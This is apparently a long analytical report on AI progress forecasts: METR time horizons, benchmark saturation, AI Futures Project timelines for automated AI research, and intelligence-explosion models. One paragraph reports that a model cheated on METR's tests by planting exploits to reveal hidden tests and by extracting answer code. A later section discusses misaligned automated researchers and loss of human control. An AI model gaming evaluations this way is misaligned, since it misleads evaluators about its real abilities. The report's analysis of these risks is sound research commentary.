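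All these estimates were shaky because there were too few long tasks. The January release had raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that the best models had nearly exhausted even the larger set. On 20 November METR published results on much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

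A 40-hour week is at the upper end of Cotra's January range, but the comparison is inexact because the set of tasks has changed. The new tasks largely resolve the complaint that METR had nothing hard enough left to test, but the results are less accurate because most of the human times are now estimates.

### When AI would reach year-long tasks

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. To reach that length from 16 hours, the 50% horizon would have to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours, so reaching a work year at that success rate takes 9.3 doublings. The table counts these doublings forward from May 2026.

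| Success rate | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (from 16 hours) | Early 2028 | September 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 80% (from 3.1 hours) | September 2028 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, AI would reach year-long tasks at 50% success before 2030. If it doubles every seven months, as in the longer record, AI would not reach them at 80% success until after 2030. Moving from the four-month to the seven-month rate adds 21 to 28 months, while raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds only 9 to 17.

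The November results change little. If the 50% horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI began to release Astra, it would reach a year in about May 2028 by doubling every 3.6 months, or around the start of 2030 by doubling every seven months.

Errors in the horizons also matter less than errors in the rate. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler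 has asked for the data to check this.

A larger correction is needed because METR's testers start each task without prior context, as a new hire would. The author and investor Ramez Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). In that case, a task that takes a specialist a year would count as 20,000 hours on METR's scale. The dates in the table would slip by another 10 months at the fastest rate, 13 months at the middle one and almost two years at the slowest.

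Nobody knows whether a one-year time horizon is the threshold that matters. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and two exhausted benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many more kinds of test than METR uses, and it has risen 14 points a year since late 2024 without slowing. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. If the best score keeps rising by 14 to 16 points a year, at the end of 2030 it will be 61 to 69 points above Astra's, compared with the 41 points between GPT-4 and Astra.

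Naam cites a rule of thumb that each five-point rise in the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. The two measures agree partly because the rule comes from the same models that make up METR's trend. The index still adds evidence about the period since May, when METR's older tasks became too easy, and it shows no slowdown.

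Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it has not released. METR estimates that this version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was only a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, though the newsletter author Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looks only at public models could see it that way. Naam points out that some of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its rivals, so the whole industry has probably not sped up as much.

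Scores on some individual benchmarks rose too fast to extrapolate. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. The later score covers 43 problems instead of the original 50, because Epoch had corrected the collection in June. Astra would still have scored 84% if it had failed all seven missing problems, so the shorter list can't explain most of the rise.

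ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments operate. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored only 0.5% in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is the fair comparison with March, and it is still a rise of about 62 percentage points in six months.

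Neither benchmark can show how far ability will go by 2030, since no score can exceed 100%. But their history makes it risky to assume that a low score today will still be low next year.

### How reliable the models would be

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, Marcus objected that half the attempts at a 16-hour task may fail, and that nobody would call a worker with that record reliable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he adds that the chart has no data at 95% or 99% success.

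METR's curve gives a rough idea of what those data might look like. For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If the curve is accurate up to 99% success, the 99% horizon is only about four minutes. It would have to double nearly eight times to reach the 50% horizon of 16 hours, so year-long tasks at 99% success would arrive around April 2031 even if horizons doubled every four months.

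This calculation is fragile. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, from which the same method yields a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the horizon at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are very similar.

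So Marcus's objection holds for the level of reliability, but METR's results show no sign that reliability has stopped improving. How much unreliability matters depends on how easily the work can be checked. A company can run an agent ten times on a programming problem and keep the version that passes its tests, but it can't do that with a research plan whose value will be known only after months of work.

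Cheating is another objection to automatic tests, and it has grown stronger in 2026. METR (2026) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may miss tasks it could have solved honestly.

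### Whether the trend carries over to real work

METR's tasks differ from most work in ways that METR lists and Witkin emphasizes. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer runs tests on it. In March 2026 Whitfill and colleagues pointed to the same gap in programming, where code can pass a benchmark's tests and still not be good enough for a project's maintainers to merge.

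Much better evidence arrived this autumn, when AI companies began publishing results from their own research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied a lot with the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

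Naam uses such data to argue that the famous charts are badly wrong. He calculates that agents' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 80% horizons derived from the Epoch index and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

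OpenAI's success rates look more encouraging at 50%. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two task lengths and treating each as the middle of its range, gives these results:

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still making the kinds of errors that cause them to fail short ones. Two points are weak evidence for a trend, and the 80% figures lie far outside the measured range, but the difference between the two horizons helps explain why people draw opposite conclusions from similar data.

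If the 50% horizon on these tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will reach 2,000 hours in late 2030. The 80% horizon would have to double almost 13 times to grow from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours. Even if each doubling took four months, it would not get there until early 2031, and so far it has grown far more slowly than that.

Agents sometimes fail because researchers assign them ambiguous or impossible tasks, or because tools break. Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI already allows for this, and he finds that his conclusions barely change. METR's human times, by contrast, come only from successful attempts, so the two scales would differ somewhat even if the agents were equally good at both kinds of task.

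METR's November tasks tested judgment more directly. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Few such tasks exist, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Anyone who extrapolates to automated research by 2030 is therefore using a trend in checkable work to predict judgment, for which nobody has established a trend.

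### The argument that language models lack essential abilities

Some critics think the extrapolation will fail because language models lack something that further growth cannot supply. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text doesn't acquire a sound model of the physical world or learn to plan in it.

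In talks since 2023, LeCun has also argued that errors compound. If each step of a task has a chance *e* of a mistake that makes the whole task fail, the chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1% error rate, an agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

The formula is correct for a fixed error rate, but the rate has not stayed fixed. On this model, the growth of the 50% horizon from 4 minutes to 16 hours implies that fatal errors per minute of human work have fallen about 240-fold. OpenAI's data also fit the formula poorly. Doubling the length of a task should square the chance of success, so a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks in October implies about 21% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 35%. Agents may be catching some of their own mistakes, although a mix of easy and hard tasks at each length would have a similar effect.

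Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models don't keep learning after training. A user can't tell a model something once and count on it to remember.

Results from 2026 have weakened the broadest version of this argument, that language models cannot cope with unfamiliar problems. Astra solves most of ARC-AGI-3, and its higher score with OpenAI's harness suggests that software around a model can make up for part of what the model lacks. Even if LeCun is right about the physical world, that would not affect the 2030 claim much, because most AI research happens on computers.

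Karpathy's objection is harder to dismiss. An agent can complete a week's work by relying on good notes, but a researcher who spends a year on a project learns things that change how she does the rest of it. METR's testers and agents both start each task with little context, so even a very long time horizon would not show whether an AI can learn on the job as she does.

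## When do forecasting models date automated coding and superintelligence?

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has built the most developed public model for using trends like these to predict when AI research will be automated. The project's forecasters have changed their dates several times. At the end of 2025, they expected AI to take over coding between late 2029 and early 2032. By November 2026, they all thought AI would probably take over all AI research in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down.

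The model has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder milestone, when AI does the programming but people still decide which experiments to run. The second, in which AI acquires research taste (the ability to pick experiments worth running), ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines that milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. In the last stage, the automated researchers speed up progress until AI matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and then reaches superintelligence.

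Effective compute connects the stages. As it grows, AI can do more of the coding, so a company can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which raise effective compute again. Research taste multiplies the value of each experiment. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster, both guess that the best human researchers have about four times the taste of the median researcher. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a delay because a better algorithm helps only after a company has trained a model with it. The delay made very fast final stages less likely.

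### Dating the Automated Coder from time horizons

The project's first model accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 and forecast a slightly stronger milestone, the superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as a system efficient enough that a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 agents for each of its researchers, with each agent coding 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* dates the milestone partly by extrapolating METR's time horizons, and the current model still includes a version of that method.

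The forecast date depends heavily on whether the horizon's doubling time stays constant or shrinks. In April 2026 Kokotajlo thought that an 80% horizon of one year would be enough for an Automated Coder. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would not reach one year until mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median at the time was mid-2028, so he must have expected the doublings to get faster. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same growth takes 25 months instead of 37, which brings the date forward to mid-2028.

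In 2025, a forecaster who writes as titotal criticized this kind of assumption. He argued that the *AI 2027* team had built the shape of the curve into its model, and that METR's few data points fitted many other curves equally well. In the example above, if today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, a steady trend would reach one year 40 months later, but the accelerating trend would reach it only 10 months later. The accelerating forecast therefore depends little on the measurements.

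The team answered that the horizon had already begun to double about every four months in 2024, that the trend might steepen further, and that AI too weak to count as a superhuman coder would still speed up research. There is also a conceptual reason to expect some steepening. Human engineers can keep a project going for years, so the horizon of an AI that fully replaced them would have no clear upper limit. But this doesn't establish when the trend will steepen, and steepening in 2035 would not support a forecast of 2028.

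By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had partly moved toward titotal's view. It listed disagreement about the curve among the method's "huge weaknesses" because different curves can lead to vastly different predictions. In 2025 Lifland had set his own median at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, to allow for undiscovered errors, and in August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had.

Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do by more than 100 times. He acknowledges that this gap is only about seven doublings, which would mean a delay of a little over two years if each doubling takes four months. If the gap keeps growing, the delay will be longer.

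### The coding uplift calculation

The project now gives the most weight to coding uplift. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives engineers no help at all, so the size of the help is the uplift minus 1. The simplest version of the method assumes that this quantity grows exponentially:

months until the Automated Coder = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and *d* is the number of months in which uplift minus 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August 2026 were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. These guesses imply that the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

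The table repeats the calculation for other starting values and for a faster doubling time that Kokotajlo derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis for the figure | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | Anthropic staff survey | May 2027 | September 2027 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | High end of METR's trial | July 2028 | May 2029 |
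| 1.04x | Low end of METR's trial | March 2029 | Spring 2030 |

Changing only the starting value moves the date by more than two and a half years at the slower rate. The target matters much less. It is 32x in the full model's median case, which would add less than four months to Kokotajlo's date.

Both sources for the starting value have known biases. METR's trial measured how much AI sped up software developers, but METR thinks the result is too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Anthropic's surveys asked employees to rate their own speedup, which people may well overestimate. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labor from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt's figure for coding alone would presumably be higher, so 2x is a reasonable compromise, but nobody has measured it.

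The growth rate is also uncertain. In the surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and then to five because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. He argues that employees' optimism would distort the growth rate only if it had increased over time, which is true if they exaggerate the benefit by a constant factor. But the first survey figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from comparing different people and different averages.

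By October, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. If that were the true coding uplift, the Automated Coder would be only four months away under Kokotajlo's other numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little effort in informal polls. METR also warned that a gain for individual workers does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

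### Revenue, and why three similar answers prove little

The project's remaining method estimates how the leading developer's yearly revenue rises with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, guesses what that revenue will be when the Automated Coder arrives, and uses both to calculate the date. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, which is about a year of progress. The project expects growth to slow soon, so it uses 5–7x a year. At 6x, a guess about the final revenue that is ten times too low makes the date about 15 months too early. Revenue also depends on things other than AI capability, such as how many of its chips a company uses to serve customers.

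All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was "struck" by this because he had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied, and this made him slightly more confident in the result.

He should probably have gained very little confidence from it. Someone who already expects automated coding in 2028 will tend to find parameter values reasonable if they fit that expectation, even without doing the calculation. The AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased in this way, and says that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before he chose his uplift parameters. The methods also share data and assumptions, since they all track the same models and use the same forecast of effective compute.

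Suppose, for illustration, that each method typically misses by 18 months. The average of the three would typically miss by about 10 months if their errors were independent, but by about 17 if the errors had a correlation of 0.8, so the two extra methods would add almost no accuracy. Similar dates from three teams that had chosen their parameters separately would be much better evidence.

### How the dates have moved

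*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explains that its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI but that their medians were somewhat later, though the title has misled many people about what they expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, gives 2028 as Kokotajlo's median and describes the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

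In a newer version of the model, released in December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence in 2034. The two medians were about three and five years later than the scenario's date of 2027, but each man's forecast had moved by only about two years since April 2025.

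Critics took the longer dates as a retreat. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term "and never was". His prediction could still come true, but a forecaster's change of mind can't show that AGI was never going to arrive in that period. Within four months, the same forecasters had reversed most of the change in their dates.

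AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend, and models released since December had stayed on it, so both forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a steady four-month doubling time, that new judgment alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. Most of the rest of his shift came from faster measured progress.

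| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

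The last two rows give dates for a harder milestone than the two rows above them, so the forecast timelines have shortened by more than the difference between the dates.

The August update changed the dates only slightly, but it clarified what they mean. Some of the forecasters had assumed that nobody would slow AI down, although their published notes implied that they had allowed for a slowdown. They now forecast what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so a late Automated Coder would not prove them wrong if governments or companies had held development back. A prediction of what will actually happen must also account for the chance of a slowdown.

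Even on that condition, the update gives a substantial chance of later dates. Brendan Halstead, its third author, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

### Grading the scenario against events

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions that can also be checked against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that the quantities it could measure were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At a steady 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

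The 65% average included one very large miss. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift, by the forecasters' own estimate, was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. The average came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, which give little direct evidence of how useful AI is. A reply on the same page noted that the leading AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction. Revenue is a better sign of real use than benchmark scores, but customers can pay a great deal for AI that does little to speed up AI research.

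The authors partly explained the shortfall in August. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, so part of the shortfall was there from the start. They still counted the shortfall as a real lag behind schedule. Uplift is the most important measure for dating automated research, so the average was a poor basis for a mid-2027 date unless uplift caught up quickly.

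### The METR report that moved the forecasts to 2027

METR reported on 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

That is a much bigger effect than a 1.7x gain in staff productivity. Faster staff don't get more chips for their experiments, so overall progress speeds up less than their work does. Greenblatt, for example, had estimated the productivity gain at 1.7x, but according to Zvi he expected overall progress to speed up only 1.15–1.3x this year.

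In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. He and his colleagues tried several ways of working out what the new figure implied:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic says AI has automated gives late 2027.
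- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7x by November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. The date becomes later if the runs must also show a speedup of only 1.2x in May.

All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They say they wrote quickly because of the urgency and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

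Most of this evidence comes from one company, so it is narrower than the number of methods suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3x or 3x. It also cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case returning to a normal pace would look like acceleration.

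Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. If AI caused 80% of that smaller gain, it would be speeding up progress by about 1.3x, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. METR says the two estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. In the first case, some of the acceleration at Anthropic isn't real.

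How far the METR report should move a forecast depends on how much someone trusted the August model. If its 4% is taken at face value, and METR had a 70% chance of reporting such a speedup if it was real and a 15% chance if it was not, the probability that the speedup is real rises only to about 16%. The 70% and 15% are invented, and the forecasters had good reason to distrust their own 4%, since a model that has left something out will give very low odds to things that happen. But they have not worked out what it left out, and they call their list of possible explanations highly preliminary. A large move toward earlier dates seems justified, but confidence in 2027 in particular does not.

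Other forecasters who follow the same evidence have shifted their forecasts less or haven't given a date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This is her reading of where a simple extrapolation leads, not her median forecast. She also said the debate most urgently needs far more, and far better, concrete evidence.

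### What people would still control

Automated coding would not itself be a loss of control. People at a company with an Automated Coder would still choose its research, judge the results and decide what to release, and they could still switch the systems off. Governments could still regulate the company. Even a Superhuman AI Researcher is defined only by its skill at AI research, and it might do exactly what its developers want.

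The AI Futures Model forecasts AI abilities, not whether people will still be in charge. Lifland and colleagues, who developed the model, argue separately that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its own successors would put people in an extremely bad position. When the November update came out, Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. His concern goes well beyond the model's forecast, because losing control would also require the automated researchers to be misaligned and people to fail to stop them.

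Readers quickly disagreed about what Lifland's warning meant. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use "no longer in control" as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. Thezvi dates particular abilities separately from the point of no return. He considers it a realistic possibility, though unlikely, that humanity will pass that point in 2027, and he gives a much higher probability to a Superhuman AI Researcher that year. The difference allows for the possibility that people will slow or stop the process after AI has learned to do the research.

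## Would automated AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

The forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 also expect progress to speed up sharply once it exists, but that isn't guaranteed. Automating research might make progress a few times faster, with no further acceleration. Or each improved system might speed up work on the next one, so that the pace keeps rising and people have much less time to react.

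In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that the second possibility should be taken seriously. Their co-authors include Hinton, his fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed but think it is strong enough that governments should prepare now.

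### How the feedback loop would work

The paper focuses on software, which covers algorithms, training data, code and how a company runs its experiments. Better chips could also drive an intelligence explosion, but they usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A company can use a better model for its own research almost immediately.

In the first half of the loop, AI enlarges the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could produce about 10¹³ tokens a day with its chips for running models. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. They allow for an error of about a factor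 of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more computing power than today's models. It also uses all the chips that now serve OpenAI's customers, though a tenth of them would still run 2 million researchers. A more serious objection is that so many researchers might not have enough chips for their experiments. If a company with 2,000 researchers added 20 million artificial ones without adding chips for experiments, each researcher's share would fall to about a ten-thousandth of what it was.

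In the second half of the loop, the enlarged workforce improves the software, and better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. Chan and colleagues think even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply a fully automated workforce 100-fold over months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

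To find out whether the loop would accelerate, the paper borrows an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the effective amount of research labor. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if it is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

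Once AI does all the research, the size of the workforce depends on the software. If a model becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Improvements in ability are harder to fit in, because the model has to count a better researcher as some number of ordinary ones. The paper assumes that this number also rises in proportion to *A*, and admits that the assumption is questionable. Putting *kA* in place of *E* and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of the software:

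growth rate of *A* = *c* × A^(λ − β)

where *c* = *k*^λ. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, it stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. In the long run, *r* is the number of times the software doubles in quality for each doubling of the workforce. With an *r* of 1.4, twice as many researchers eventually produce software good enough to run more than twice as many researchers again.

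For their worked example, Chan and colleagues average estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only about 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long better software now takes to double the efficiency of training. Reaching ten times today's pace takes about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add up the time:

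4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The table compares this example to a steady case and a fading case with the invented values λ = 0.80 and β = 1.00.

| Time needed for | Accelerating (*r* ≈ 1.39) | Steady (*r* = 1) | Fading (*r* = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
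| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Sixth doubling | 1.2 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 3 years 4 months | 6 years 3 months |

All three cases start at today's pace, which leaves out the jump in speed when millions of artificial researchers begin work. That jump could be dangerous even if *r* is below 1, because the value of *r* matters most for what happens afterwards. Suppose that, in the fading case, automation multiplied the effective workforce by ten overnight. Progress would jump to 6.3 times its old pace, then slow down and return to the old pace after about two years. But the first six months would bring more than two years' worth of progress at the old pace. These figures don't account for any shortage of chips, but they show that a company could compress years of progress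 into months without an *r* above 1.

### How well anyone knows the returns to research

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90% credible intervals are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09 in one area, 0.38 to 2.71 in another, and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, so in those areas the data are compatible with progress that fades.

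The worked example also uses a strange value of λ, 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, even though researchers usually get in each other's way. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes λ to be at most 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the acceleration in the example would disappear.

That change is probably too harsh, because the two numbers are hard to estimate separately. If the workforce and the software have both grown at steady rates, the historical record gives only the ratio between those rates, *r*, so a lower λ would come with a lower β. Keeping *r* at 1.39 and setting λ to 1 makes β about 0.72, and progress reaches ten times today's pace after 23 months instead of 17. The odd value of λ therefore makes the timing less certain but doesn't much weaken the case for acceleration.

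A bigger problem is that AI companies were adding computing power very quickly throughout the period the data cover, so some apparent software improvements may have worked only because of the extra chips. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make *r* look too high. On the steady-growth reading, the answer would change if a little over a quarter of the measured software progress really came from computing power, because an *r* of 1.39 would then fall below 1.

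Other errors push the estimate down. Most studies measure improvements in pre-training and leave out later training and the tools that developers build around a model. They also count researchers without adjusting for quality, though even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one exceptional one. If smarter systems can make discoveries that no number of weaker ones could, gains in ability would add more to the effective workforce than the estimate assumes.

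It's unclear whether some other errors make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting the people who had published papers in a field, so their result depends on where they drew the field's boundary. Existing estimates also track the efficiency of training, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on the efficiency of finished models. And economists have tested equations like this one on growth of a few percent a year, which is a poor guide to a workforce that multiplies within months.

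A central estimate above 1 is still some evidence for acceleration and supports treating an explosion as a real possibility. But the intervals and the effect of computing power make it hard to be confident that *r* is above 1.

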